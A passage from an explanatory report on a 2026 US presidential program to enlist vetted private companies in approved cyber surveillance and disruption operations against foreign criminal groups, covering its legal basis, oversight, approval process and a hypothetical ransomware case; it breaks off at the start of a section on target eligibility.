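# The US program to enlist private companies in cyber operations against foreign criminals

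## What is the program, and where did it come from?

In October 2026 the Trump administration moved to appoint leaders for a program under which private American companies would hack foreign criminal groups on the federal government's behalf. DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported that officials had not yet decided how to pay or protect the companies.

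President Trump ordered the program on 12 August 2026 in a memorandum to his cabinet and security agencies, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026). Companies that pass federal vetting would conduct surveillance operations, which covertly access a computer system without authorization to collect information, and effects operations, which manipulate, disrupt, degrade or destroy a system or the data on it. The targets are foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime against the US government, Americans or American interests, and that are neither part of a foreign government nor wholly run by one. Two officials, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, oversee the program and must approve each operation in writing. Trump gave them 60 days, until 11 October, to write the operating procedures. The memorandum did not itself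 authorize any company to hack, and in mid-October the administration was still preparing to enlist companies.

### The crimes and what they cost

The White House fact sheet released with the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), lists ransomware, phishing, financial fraud, sextortion and impersonation scams. In a ransomware attack, criminals break into an organization's systems and hold its data hostage, or threaten to leak it, until the victim pays. In an investment scam, the criminal persuades the victim to put money, now mostly cryptocurrency, into a fraudulent investment. Organized gangs run many of these schemes with the forced labor of trafficked people, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026), and the cryptocurrency schemes alone took $7.2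 billion from Americans in 2025. In sextortion, someone online claims to have revealing images of the victim and threatens violence or publication unless the victim sends more. The FBI received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion in 2025 and referred over 5,700 of them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. According to the White House, one in seven young people who experienced sextortion as minors reported harming themselves in response.

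The usual figure for total cybercrime losses comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims. Victims reported losing $20.877 billion in 2025, up 26% from the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026), and fraud made up 85% of that. The 2020 total was $4.2 billion. The breakdown below combines Security Boulevard's figures with those in CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025*.

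| Selected crimes reported to the FBI, 2025 | Reported losses |
|---|---|
| Investment fraud | almost $8.65 billion |
| Business email compromise (fraud through hijacked or faked company email) | almost $3.05 billion |
| Tech support scams | more than $2.1 billion |
| Government impersonation | $798 million |
| Account takeover | $359.7 million |
| Extortion | $122.5 million |
| Ransomware | $32.3 million |

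The ransomware loss figure looks very small for a crime that all 16 critical infrastructure sectors reported last year, and it is probably too low. The FBI warned that reported losses understate the full operational impact of such attacks, according to Security Point Break (2026). Many victims of every kind of cybercrime also never file a complaint, so the true total is higher by an unknown amount.

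In other ways, the figure is too broad. The White House attributes the loss to "American consumers", but the FBI's total includes businesses, and complaints from abroad accounted for nearly $1.6 billion. The total also includes reported losses regardless of who caused them, so it is not an estimate of what foreign gangs took, let alone of what the program could prevent. The breakdown does show fairly clearly that scams that persuade people to hand over money account for far more of the reported losses than ransomware, and they still would if the ransomware figure were several times higher.

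### Why a victim may not hack back

A company that has lost its data to one of these gangs may not break into the gang's computers to retrieve it. *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Olsen, Geltzer and colleagues, 2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, explains why. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorization, and courts have read that very broadly, treating such access much like trespass. The act also prohibits knowingly sending code that intentionally damages a computer without authorization, where "damage" means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. Self-defense does not excuse breaking either rule, even when the computer belongs to the thief. A company may generally defend itself inside its own network, but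 it very likely breaks the law if it monitors the intruder's machines, floods them with traffic to knock them offline, or infects them with ransomware. The act exempts the lawfully authorized work of law enforcement agencies, and the program appears to rest on that exemption.

"Hack back" is the common name for this kind of private counterattack without government direction. The objections to it are practical as well as legal. Olsen and colleagues warn that the victim may misattribute the attack and strike the wrong party, cause collateral damage, or provoke escalation, since the target may retaliate or have a government behind it.

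### From privateers to the August memorandum

Members of Congress have tried before to loosen the ban. Representative Tom Graves of Georgia introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019, but Congress did not pass it. The bill would have given hacked companies a defense against prosecution under the CFAA for certain steps outside their own networks, such as tracing the intruder.

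Another proposal is modeled on the letter of marque, a government license for a private shipowner to attack enemy vessels and keep what the crew captured. Advocates of a cyber version would license companies to go after hackers in the same way. The Constitution, drafted in 1787, gives Congress the power to grant such letters, so the concept is older than the 1800s origin given in *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. Two Republican congressmen have introduced bills for cyber "privateers" since Trump returned to office in 2025, according to NPR's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals*.

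Executive branch officials discussed a different approach, which was to contract out offensive cyber operations. Officials in Joe Biden's White House had talked about this without settling on a policy. The Trump administration was more receptive, and it had new money to spend. The tax and spending law of 2025 set aside $1 billion for offensive cyber operations without prescribing how to spend it. That September, Alexei Bulazel, the senior cyber official on the National Security Council, told a security conference that the administration was "unapologetic, unafraid to do offensive cyber."

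Bloomberg News published the first detailed public account of the plan on 12 December 2025, in a story reprinted as Insurance Journal's *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025). People familiar with a roughly five-page draft of a new national cyber strategy told Bloomberg that it called for the government to unleash private businesses against foreign adversaries, both criminal and state-sponsored. The draft gave few details on how. Bloomberg's sources expected an executive order to define the companies' role and perhaps give them more legal protection, and thought legislation might also be needed. They said a growing number of officials believed that the country needed more capacity, and that companies could free the military and the intelligence agencies for work only they can do. Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull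 Legal Limits* (2026) reported that by February 2026 the plan was raising questions about how far companies could go without inviting retaliation or legal trouble.

On 6 March 2026 the administration released the finished strategy, the White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026). Its key sentence on companies promises to "unleash the private sector by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks". Some people read that as an invitation to hack, and others as an invitation to share information. Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay (2026), in *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations*, took it as a proposal to authorize private offensive operations that raised old questions with few new answers. Olsen and colleagues expected bigger government contracts and no change to the rules on hacking back. The national cyber director,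 Sean Cairncross, played it down further, saying in remarks covered in CyberScoop's *Trump administration isn’t pushing companies to conduct cyber offense* that the administration did not aspire to enlist companies to conduct offensive operations and wanted them to help the government by keeping it informed of the threats they face.

On the day the strategy was released, Trump also signed Executive Order 14390, the White House's *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (2026). It gave five departments 60 days to review their tools against foreign criminal groups and 120 days, until 4 July, to send the president an action plan. The plan had to identify the groups behind scam centers and cybercrime, propose ways to dismantle them, and provide for a new operational cell to coordinate the federal effort. Trump placed that cell in the National Coordination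 Center (NCC), which is part of the federal Homeland Security Task Force and now has to create and manage the program.

Companies appear in Executive Order 14390 mainly as suppliers. The action plan was to describe how the Justice Department and Homeland Security would use commercial cybersecurity firms' technical capabilities, threat intelligence and insights to identify, track and disrupt criminals. The order mentions "potential offensive actions" as part of the national response but does not assign any of them to a company.

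In the August memorandum, Trump wrote that the country had long made too little use of American businesses' abilities against criminal networks. He ordered the NCC to authorize participating companies, meaning those it accepts into the program, to conduct operations themselves. That is hard to reconcile with what Cairncross had said in the spring. *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* (Clarke, Daskal and Kelleher, 2026) presents the memorandum as the next step after the March strategy and executive order. That is the correct sequence of documents, but neither March document committed the government to having company employees break into a criminal group's computers.

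### Hack back, contracting and the program

Under the August memorandum, a participating company would act under a federal contract, against a criminal group, and only after the two officials had approved that particular operation. This differs from hacking back, in which a company picks its own target and acts on its own authority. Independent counterattacks remain banned, and the program would give no extra protection to a participating company that struck a hacker without approval. News coverage has tended to conflate the program with hacking back. Cybersecurity Dive, for instance, loosely described it as Washington's biggest move so far toward letting companies "hack back" at foreign states in the country's name.

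The program does not revive letters of marque either, although NPR found proponents of privateering praising it online. Privateers sailed with a general license and lived off what they seized, whereas the August memorandum contains no general license and promises no share of seized money.

The program partly resembles hack back because a victim could initiate an operation and possibly help pay for it. Participating companies may sign commercial agreements with other private businesses, receive threat information from them, and use it to propose operations to the NCC. A bank that has lost money to a scam gang could therefore take its evidence to a participating company, which could ask the government for permission to hit back. Federal officials would decide whether to allow the operation.

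Ordinary contracting is a closer precedent, and it makes the program look less new. CSIS says private firms have long signed federal contracts for offensive cyber operations, supplying capabilities, access, or effects within their own infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive also notes that a select few defense contractors already help the government with its hacking. Some large companies lawfully disrupt criminals without such contracts. Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit uses legal tools to dismantle criminals' infrastructure, and Google recently set up its own disruption unit.

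As far as the public record shows, contractors have mostly not carried out attacks themselves. Olsen and colleagues trace this to the doctrine of "inherently governmental" activities, which only the government may perform. Agencies have interpreted the doctrine cautiously and kept contractors away from operations that might have real-world effects or harm third parties. The distinction has become less clear as contractors help with preparatory work inside adversaries' networks. Because the government classifies so much of its hacking, outsiders cannot rule out that a contractor has already carried out an attack.

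The program appears to be the first publicly ordered by a president in which companies would themselves break into and disrupt foreign criminals' systems, with law enforcement departments in charge of work that has usually belonged to the military and the intelligence agencies. No one can show that it is the first time companies will hack for the government. The program also seems unusual internationally. Scott Shackelford, a professor of business law at Indiana University, told Cybersecurity Dive that even the Western countries that have followed the United States into more aggressive cyber operations have not used private companies in this way.

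## Who runs the program, and to whom do they answer?

Trump gave the program to the National Coordination Center (NCC), which his administration had set up for another purpose. The center originated in Executive Order 14159, "Protecting the American People Against Invasion", which he signed on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Most of that order deals with immigration enforcement. In section 6, Trump directed the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security to establish task forces in every state against cartels, foreign gangs and other transnational criminal organizations, and to provide a center to coordinate them (section 6(d)). Lawyers at Paul, Weiss call the NCC an "operational command center", while ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication on legal technology, says it has an "unusual pedigree" for this kind of work.

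The choice of the NCC makes some sense, because the gangs behind ransomware and scam centers are transnational criminal organizations too, and Trump had already placed his new cybercrime cell there in March. The center also exists to make agencies work together, which the program will need, because a company's operation could spoil one that the FBI, the military or an intelligence agency is already running. But coordinating action against smugglers and gangs inside the United States is poor preparation for judging whether a company should break into a server in another country, and the August memorandum gives the NCC no new staff or budget for that job.

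The NCC is supposed to run the program day to day. Companies submit their proposals to it, disclose their contracts with other businesses and agencies, and keep it informed of what they are doing in criminals' systems. They must also alert it immediately if they discover that an operation has exceeded its approved limits.

### The two executive directors

Two executive directors run the program. The attorney general designates the one from the Justice Department, and the secretary of homeland security designates the other. Trump set no rank, qualifications or term of office for either post and did not provide for Senate confirmation, so each department head can pick a current official and presumably replace that person at will. He also did not specify how the two directors relate to the head of the NCC.

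*White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Chertoff, 2026) interprets the choice of the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security as a sign that the program would focus on law enforcement. The memorandum supports this reading by describing the program as part of lawful operations "carried out by Federal law enforcement". But CSIS notes that offensive cyber operations normally rely on Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the military, or Title 50, which covers intelligence work. The FBI and the intelligence office at Homeland Security have some Title 50 authority, but neither department has any Title 10 authority. According to CSIS, it is unclear which authority the companies would act under.

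Each director may approve operations by "personnel of their respective departments" after coordinating with the other. In government usage, coordination does not always mean consent, so this provision alone would let one director go ahead over the other's objection. But Trump also requires "the Program Executive Directors" to review every proposed operation and approve it in writing, which suggests that both have to sign. He named no one to break a tie, so a serious disagreement would presumably go to the attorney general and the secretary, and then to the White House.

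The phrase about department personnel causes a bigger problem, because a company's employees are not obviously personnel of either department. ComplexDiscovery sets out two readings: either the companies carry out the operations under government supervision, or they build tools and propose targets while federal employees do the hacking. Lawyers at Wiley Rein treated the question as unresolved two days after Trump signed the memorandum, and Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) also leaves it open. The answer affects how much legal risk a company would run, among other things.

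The first reading fits the rest of the text better. Trump defined participating companies as ones that "will be authorized to conduct cyber operations", and he wanted them to have a record of performing such operations. A company must also stop if it finds that an operation has hit the wrong target. These rules would be strange for firms that only supplied tools. But if company employees do the hacking, the sentence giving the directors power of approval does not clearly cover the program's main activity. The operating procedures or the memorandum's classified annex could fix that, if the annex has not already done so.

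Neither director may approve an operation that is likely to have a critical outcome, which means death, serious injury, or an act that amounts to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The public text does not name a more senior official who could approve one. The limit covers only likely outcomes, so the directors could approve an operation with a small risk of hurting someone.

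### The October deadline

Trump left most of the practical detail to the operating procedures. The directors had to write them by 11 October, in coordination with the Homeland Security Council, a White House body that advises the president on domestic security. Under the memorandum, no one may approve an operation that does not comply with the procedures, so the program cannot start until they exist.

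DiMolfetta (2026), in *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role*, reported on 9 September that the Justice Department was working through rules for companies' part in hacking criminal groups. The FBI, which belongs to that department, was meanwhile seeking more frequent disruption operations of its own. On 15 October, four days after the deadline, DiMolfetta reported that the administration was moving to staff the program's leadership. This probably refers to the executive directors, who hold the only leadership posts the memorandum creates, and perhaps also to managers under them.

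The timing suggests that the administration missed its deadline, because the officials who were supposed to write the procedures had apparently not all started their jobs when the procedures were due. This is not proof, because the attorney general and the secretary could have designated the directors in August and spent October hiring the directors' staff, or department lawyers could have drafted the procedures before the directors arrived.

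Trump listed fourteen things that the procedures must cover, from vetting standards to yearly evaluations of each company. Payment and protection from lawsuits are not among them, so the directors could have finished the procedures on time even though both questions are unsettled.

As of early December 2026, the administration does not appear to have announced finished procedures, and no contract with a participating company seems to have been reported. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that the procedures are unfinished, since Trump did not order the directors to publish them and the directors could have completed them privately. A signed contract would be better evidence that the program had begun, because every participating company needs one with either the Justice Department or Homeland Security.

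### Who checks the directors

The directors must report every year to the White House homeland security adviser, who is also deputy chief of staff for policy, and to the national cyber director, who runs the White House office for cybersecurity policy. The first report is due on 8 February 2027, 180 days after Trump signed the memorandum. Trump asked only for a report "detailing the status of the Program", so the directors could write a few pages about hiring and leave out the number of operations, any mistakes and the effect on the gangs. They do not have to send the report to Congress or publish any of it.

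The departments' own leaders are the more immediate check, since they choose the directors. The Homeland Security Council is another, though perhaps a temporary one. Trump required the directors to work with the council when they first wrote the procedures, but he did not mention it when he told them to keep improving the procedures afterward. The directors may therefore be able to loosen their own rules later without the council's involvement.

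The Justice Department, which supplies one of the directors, is also responsible for several of the other safeguards. The procedures must include a Justice Department review of any activity that is aimed at an American or otherwise raises a constitutional or legal obligation, to ensure it has the necessary authorization before the directors approve it. A company that finds it has mistakenly entered an American's computer must stop and tell the NCC, which tells the Justice Department. The department can assign these reviews to lawyers who have no part in the program, which would make the reviews a stronger safeguard. But the memorandum does not require anyone to notify a person or body outside the executive branch. A judge would be involved only where the law already requires a court's permission.

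Outsiders would also have trouble telling whether the directors were following the rules, because two parts of the procedures must conform to the classified annex. These are the workflow, which includes deconfliction with other agencies, and the framework for making sure that companies hit only eligible criminal groups. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a gang that knew exactly how officials chose targets could use the rules to avoid being chosen, and deconfliction involves other agencies' secret operations. But these are the parts that an outside critic would most want to read, and publishing the rest would not make up for their absence.

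Both departments have inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct. The memorandum does not take away their powers, but it gives them no particular role in the program. It also creates no right that a person could enforce in court against the government. Someone whose computer a company wrongly damaged could not sue on the ground that the directors had broken the memorandum's rules, and would need to rely on some other law.

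### A new national cyber director

One of the two officials due to receive the February report has since left. Sean Cairncross said in the spring that he was not talking about companies conducting cyber offense, but by the end of September he was defending the program. He argued that letting businesses help the government deter cybercrime would benefit all Americans (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*).

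After Cairncross left, Trump named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting director on 19 November. According to *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar* (Matishak, 2026), he decided within days to nominate her for the permanent job. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is to run the office until the Senate confirms her. If confirmation takes longer than about two months, Clayton will receive the program's first report.

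Clayton's other duties could weaken this check or strengthen it. He already leads the intelligence agencies and chairs the administration's commission on artificial intelligence, and *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the cyber job as a temporary addition. He may not give much attention to a new program in two other departments. But he is unusually well placed to notice if a company's operation interferes with an intelligence agency's.

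The temporary arrangement is also close to an idea CSIS had already raised. CSIS wants the White House, preferably through the cyber director's office, to set measures for judging how well the program is governed. After the first year, officials would use them to decide whether the Justice Department and Homeland Security should keep overseeing the program or hand that job to the director of national intelligence. Clayton's appointment does not transfer oversight, because as acting cyber director he would receive a report on the program, but the two executive directors would still have the power to approve operations.

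### Congress

Trump gave Congress no part in running the program, and it is not clear which committees would oversee it. CSIS says the homeland security committees have a claim through the Department of Homeland Security and the judiciary committees through the Justice Department, while the intelligence committees could argue that the work overlaps with spying. CSIS worries that if they all share the job, some matters will be missed because each committee assumes another is watching. It wants the White House to settle the question with congressional leaders and make sure that Congress supports the program.

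The Record's *Trump taps cyber firms to go on offensive against criminals* carried an early comment on the memorandum from Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the top Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee.

Existing law may not require the administration to tell Congress about these operations. Congress wrote its main notification rules for the military and the intelligence agencies. The defense secretary must notify the congressional defense committees within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation, and the president must report covert actions to the intelligence committees. The first rule would not cover an operation run by the Justice Department or Homeland Security, and the second exempts traditional law enforcement activities. It is debatable whether paying a company to disable a criminal's server abroad is traditional, but the administration could argue that it is,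 and on that reading neither rule would require a report.

Congress has other ways to get answers. Its committees can call the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security to testify, and senators can question Davies about the program before they vote on her nomination. Congress also controls the program's funding, since Trump made the program "subject to the availability of appropriations". Lawmakers can require regular reports on what the companies do as a condition of that funding.

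## How would an operation go from proposal to action?

The August memorandum sets out the main steps and leaves the details to the operating procedures. A company receives information about a threat, proposes an operation to the NCC and prepares a file on it. Other agencies check the proposal against their own work. The two executive directors confer and approve the operation in writing. The company then acts under federal supervision and reports back.

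### The two kinds of operation

A surveillance operation's primary purpose must be to collect information, which can include information for a later effects operation. The definition covers people who exceed their permission to use a system as well as people who have no permission.

Some interference also counts as surveillance. The definition covers acts that are "essential and inherent" to the spying, "such as manipulation or temporary disruption", as long as the operator does not intend to cause physical effects or to affect whether the infrastructure is usable. Trump set no time limit for "temporary". An interruption so brief that a gang hardly noticed it would probably qualify, but locking the gang out for a day would not.

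The definition of an effects operation covers computers, data, and the physical infrastructure that computers control. Deleting a gang's files, shutting down its scam website, or cutting the power to a building would all count.

The definition of surveillance depends on purpose and intention, while that of an effects operation depends on results. A company that set out to spy and accidentally crashed a server would arguably have conducted both. Either kind needs written approval, so officials would see the proposal under either label. But the label may affect how closely they examine it, and a company could be tempted to describe a borderline plan as surveillance.

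Much of this wording comes from Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, which President Obama signed in 2012. PPD-20 treated essential acts as part of intelligence collection "even if they create cyber effects". The August memorandum is slightly stricter because it excludes interference that the operator intends to be physical or disabling.

### From a tip to an operations package

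A business may pass threat information to a participating company only if the information comes from the business's normal activities. A bank could share its records of a fraud, for example, but presumably not anything it obtained by hacking the fraudster. Federal, state, local, tribal and territorial agencies may also point out threats, in enough detail for the company to propose a response, so a city could report a ransomware attack on its payroll system.

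The victim's own lawyers could cause the first delay because, as Chertoff notes, the memorandum gives businesses no new legal protection for sharing such information with a participating company.

The company then sends the NCC an operations package. Trump did not define the term, but Chertoff takes it to mean a proposal that identifies the targets and explains how the company would proceed. The directors must write standard templates for these packages. They must also write rubrics for identifying targets. The templates would make it easier for officials to notice what a company has left out. Trump also told the NCC to automate parts of the program where appropriate, which might speed up the paperwork, but the directors must still review every package.

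It is unclear how much one package could cover. If each server needs its own package, a gang could stay ahead of the program by renting new servers. If one package could cover everything a gang uses over six months, the company could keep up, but the directors would be approving actions against machines nobody had yet identified.

### Deconfliction and written approval

Deconfliction means checking with other agencies that an operation will not disrupt one of theirs. The August memorandum requires these checks across federal law enforcement, the intelligence agencies and the Departments of State, the Treasury, War and Justice. CSIS also worries that a company could disrupt an ally's operation, but the public list of those to consult does not include allies.

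Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, gave a more ordinary example in a discussion summarized in the institute's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). He did not want a company "blowing up DOJ's spot" when prosecutors were about to indict someone. If a gang loses its servers the week before the arrests, its members may realize that someone is watching and scatter.

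The public text sets no deadline for agencies to respond and doesn't establish whether an agency's objection would block an operation or only count against it. Those rules could be in the classified annex. CSIS points out that deconfliction must also comply with classification rules. Officials may therefore have to reject a proposal without telling the company why, and a company that received several unexplained refusals about the same server could guess that an agency already had access to it.

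Once the directors have coordinated, the company needs their written "approval and direction", so the document also serves as the company's instructions. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, advises companies to keep proof of approval for each activity. They would need it if anyone later disputed what the government had allowed.

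### Critical outcomes and lesser harms

The critical outcomes that the directors must avoid include death, serious injury and a use of force. To judge whether a cyber operation is a use of force, the Pentagon considers whether it causes injury or damage that would count as force if a missile or a mine had caused it, according to Chesney (2020) in *The Pentagon's General Counsel on the Law of Military Operations in Cyberspace*. Deleting a gang's data would almost certainly not count as force. Cutting the power to a scam compound where trafficked workers live might count, and it could also break the rule against serious injury.

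Chertoff notes that it is unclear whether a more senior official could approve operations that the directors may not, or whether those operations are off limits. The restriction applies only to the directors, and a president can issue another order, so the program's rules are probably not a permanent ban. But the public text doesn't include a way for a company to request such approval.

Many serious harms fall short of a critical outcome. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law (2026) asks whether officials will also assess the risk of major service outages, lost or exposed data, economic damage, and effects on systems that the target does not control. The procedures must take account of other "United States Government equities", which are the government's own interests and do not obviously include those of private individuals abroad, such as shopkeepers.

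PPD-20 had a wider test. It required the president's specific approval for any operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", which included loss of life, significant retaliation against the United States, significant property damage, serious harm to foreign policy and serious economic impact on the country. This applied even to operations under law enforcement authority. Under the August memorandum, the two directors could approve an operation likely to cause a diplomatic crisis, provided it was unlikely to hurt anyone or amount to force. They might well refuse or consult their superiors first, but the public text does not require either.

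### Supervision and the duty to stop

Companies may act only on the government's behalf and under its supervision. The White House fact sheet uses weaker language than the memorandum, describing companies that "help conduct" operations. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law asks who would deal with a company day to day, and who would decide what to do if circumstances changed suddenly. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's Cybersecurity Unit, said in the Institute for Security and Technology discussion that companies would be protected only if they followed the government's directions, with no discretion of their own. That would be difficult because a company may not know what a criminal's system looks like until it gets in. It would need a supervisor with the authority to answer its questions quickly.

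The strictest safeguards concern a "United States person", a term that covers citizens, permanent residents and most American companies. When an operation is aimed at one, the Justice Department's review covers any permission needed from a court as well as from officials. Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program to Allow Private Sector to Engage* (2026) explains that a company working under federal control could count as a state actor, which the Constitution restricts as it does the police, so some surveillance operations might need a court warrant.

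Jason Kikta, another participant in the Institute for Security and Technology discussion, read these protections as a guard against accidental but not deliberate targeting of Americans. He is right that the memorandum does not prohibit deliberate targeting, but it does require whatever permission existing law demands, so the protection is only as strong as that law.

A company that exceeds its approved limits, for example by entering any system in the United States, must stop, report the mistake and carry out "minimization procedures". In surveillance law, minimization means limiting how much information about Americans the government collects, keeps and shares. The directors still have to decide what a company must delete and how soon. Chertoff adds that it is unclear what the Justice Department would do after such a report, or what remedy the affected American would have.

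Companies must also warn the NCC immediately if they discover an imminent cyberattack on American critical infrastructure, such as a power grid or a water system. The NCC must then tell the Justice Department, but the memorandum does not require either of them to tell the utility at risk. They would surely do so in most cases, but a written duty would be safer. The same warning rule applies if a company comes to believe that an approved operation may have a critical outcome, but the public text does not expressly require it to stop.

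### A hypothetical case: a leak site on a shared server

Suppose a ransomware group steals patient records from a chain of American clinics and threatens to publish them unless the chain pays within ten days. The records would go on the group's leak site, a website where it posts the data of victims who refuse to pay. The group rents space for the site on a server abroad that also hosts the websites of a school, a travel agency and some small shops. The case is invented, but the questions it raises all come from the memorandum's rules.

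The clinics give a participating company the ransom note and the address of the site. The company could propose a surveillance operation, which could help identify the people who run the site and show which other victims' data is on it. It could also propose an effects operation to take the site offline or delete the stolen files. The clinics would probably prefer deletion, but the group is likely to have copies elsewhere, so the company should state in its package that the operation might only gain the clinics some time.

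Next, the company has to show that the site belongs to the group and that the group is an eligible target. The clinics have ten days, but CSIS warns that checking a gang's ties to a foreign government could take months of intelligence work.

The server's other customers are a harder problem. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law asks how officials would handle infrastructure that criminals share with legitimate users, and Paul, Weiss also warns of harm to innocent third parties on the same system. Shutting down the whole server would take the school and the shops offline along with the leak site. The directors could approve that because it is not a critical outcome. They could not approve it if one of the customers were a medical practice that kept its prescriptions there, because serious injury might then be likely. Someone therefore has to identify the customers, which may take a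 surveillance operation with its own package.

Deconfliction could stop the plan. The FBI may be watching the server to identify the group's leaders, while the Treasury traces the ransom payments. The State Department may object because the operation might break the law of a host country that is helping with another case. The FBI might have good reason to leave the site alone, even if the patients' records then became public. The memorandum contains no rule for weighing a future arrest against harm to present victims.

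Justice Department lawyers would have to decide whether a court must authorize copying the stolen files, which contain Americans' medical records, and how much of the data the company could keep. The copying might not count as targeting the patients, but it would give their records to a government contractor. If an American owned one of the shops, the lawyers would also have to consider whether the company would be entering a system under an American's control.

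Say the directors approve an operation on the eighth day, limited to the leak site. The company starts work and discovers it has entered a second server, in Virginia, where the group stores its files. It has to stop, limit the data it keeps and notify the NCC, even though those files are the ones the clinics most want deleted. The Justice Department could perhaps go to a judge about the Virginia server, but that would be a separate process. Meanwhile, the group might move its site to another host. The company would then have permission to act against a server the group no longer used. Whether it needed a new package would depend on how broadly the directors had written their approval.

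### What earlier rules suggest about speed and review

Officials have argued about such delays for more than a decade. Obama kept PPD-20 secret, but Edward Snowden, who leaked National Security Agency documents, gave it to The Guardian, which published it in June 2013, according to EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity*. PPD-20 required agencies planning effects operations to coordinate with one another and make all reasonable efforts to identify the targets' owners and locations and who else might be affected. Agencies generally needed the consent of any country where they expected effects, except for approved military action, self-defense and cases the president exempted. PPD-20 largely exempted law enforcement from these rules, so they might not have governed the leak-site operation. The president would still have had to approve the operation if it was likely to have significant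 consequences, and the agencies would have had to coordinate if it threatened another agency's work.

Trump rescinded PPD-20 in August 2018 and replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which is still classified. MeriTalk reported that Congress did not see it for more than a year. In a 2022 letter excerpted in WisPolitics' *Cyberspace Solarium Co-Chairs Urge President Biden to Maintain Cyberdeterrence Posture*, Representative Mike Gallagher and Senator Angus King wrote that various agencies could use the process, but that it mainly delegated "well-defined authorities" to the secretary of defense. Chesney gives the publicly known limits, which appear below.

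| | PPD-20 (2012) | NSPM-13 (2018) | August memorandum (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main users | Military and intelligence agencies | Defense Department | Companies under contract to Justice or Homeland Security |
| Who approves | The president, if significant consequences are likely; otherwise the agencies, after coordination | The secretary of defense, within delegated limits | The executive directors |
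| Harm beyond the usual approver's power | Death, major retaliation or property damage, serious diplomatic or economic harm | Use of force, death, destruction, significant economic impact | Death, serious injury, use of force or armed attack |
| Public text | Leaked in full | None | Published, except for an annex |

Supporters of NSPM-13 say it made operations much faster. WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says* reported that view from a senior White House cybersecurity official in 2019. John Bolton, who was Trump's national security adviser when the rules changed, later wrote that the old process had been "frozen solid". Both judgments come from people who made the change or worked for the president who did. The operations are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot check how much time the new rules saved or whether mistakes increased. Defenders of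 PPD-20 valued its slow process because it made agencies consider the possible repercussions of an attack.

The argument resumed under President Biden, over a problem much like the leak site. CyberScoop's *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops* described a dispute between the State and Defense Departments about when to tell a country that the United States planned to act against an adversary's server on its territory. Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argued that operations with greater diplomatic risk or more destructive effects should get a broader and more senior review. Gary Corn, a former general counsel of US Cyber Command, did not object to notification in every case, but said that sending individual decisions back to the National Security Council would undermine the purpose of delegation. The departments reached a compromise that would give State more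 say, but Biden had not signed it when CyberScoop published the article.

According to the Wiley Rein alert, the August memorandum's review and approval process resembles NSPM-13's in many respects. Both leave decisions to officials below the president. But NSPM-13 was meant to let the Pentagon act without returning to the White House each time, whereas a participating company must return to the directors with every package. Chertoff thinks the emphasis on deconfliction may show that the government recognizes it needs to move more slowly as it brings in companies. The comparison could soon be outdated, since the administration planned to re-examine NSPM-13, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*.

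Leiserson doubts that the program can act quickly and also keep companies from interfering with government operations. Giving companies more freedom makes interference more likely, and the checks that prevent it use up the time the companies were supposed to save. Officials could reduce this conflict by doing some of the work in advance. CSIS proposes that the government give companies a list of permitted targets and the intelligence on them. Agencies could then settle whether a gang was eligible and whether anyone objected to action against it before a victim called. The directors could also approve a limited set of actions against a gang for several weeks at a time. They would still need a final check before each action, because an investigation could begin after the list was drawn up.

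The August memorandum has no emergency exception like the one in PPD-20, which allowed the secretary of defense and other department heads, under strict conditions, to act against an imminent threat to life or critical infrastructure without the president's prior approval. A company that saw a gang about to disable a hospital could warn the NCC but could not intervene until it had written approval. That is probably the right rule for a contractor, which could easily misread what it was seeing. But it makes the program better suited to planned operations against scam networks that stay in place for months than to rescuing a victim who has ten days to pay.

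## Who could be targeted when criminals and governments overlap?

The directors can approve an operation only after someone establishes that the target is an eligible criminal group. The White House memorandum excludes groups that are part of a foreign government or wholly run by one. Many large gangs have some tie to a government, so the program's reach depends heavily on this exclusion.

### The definition, clause by clause

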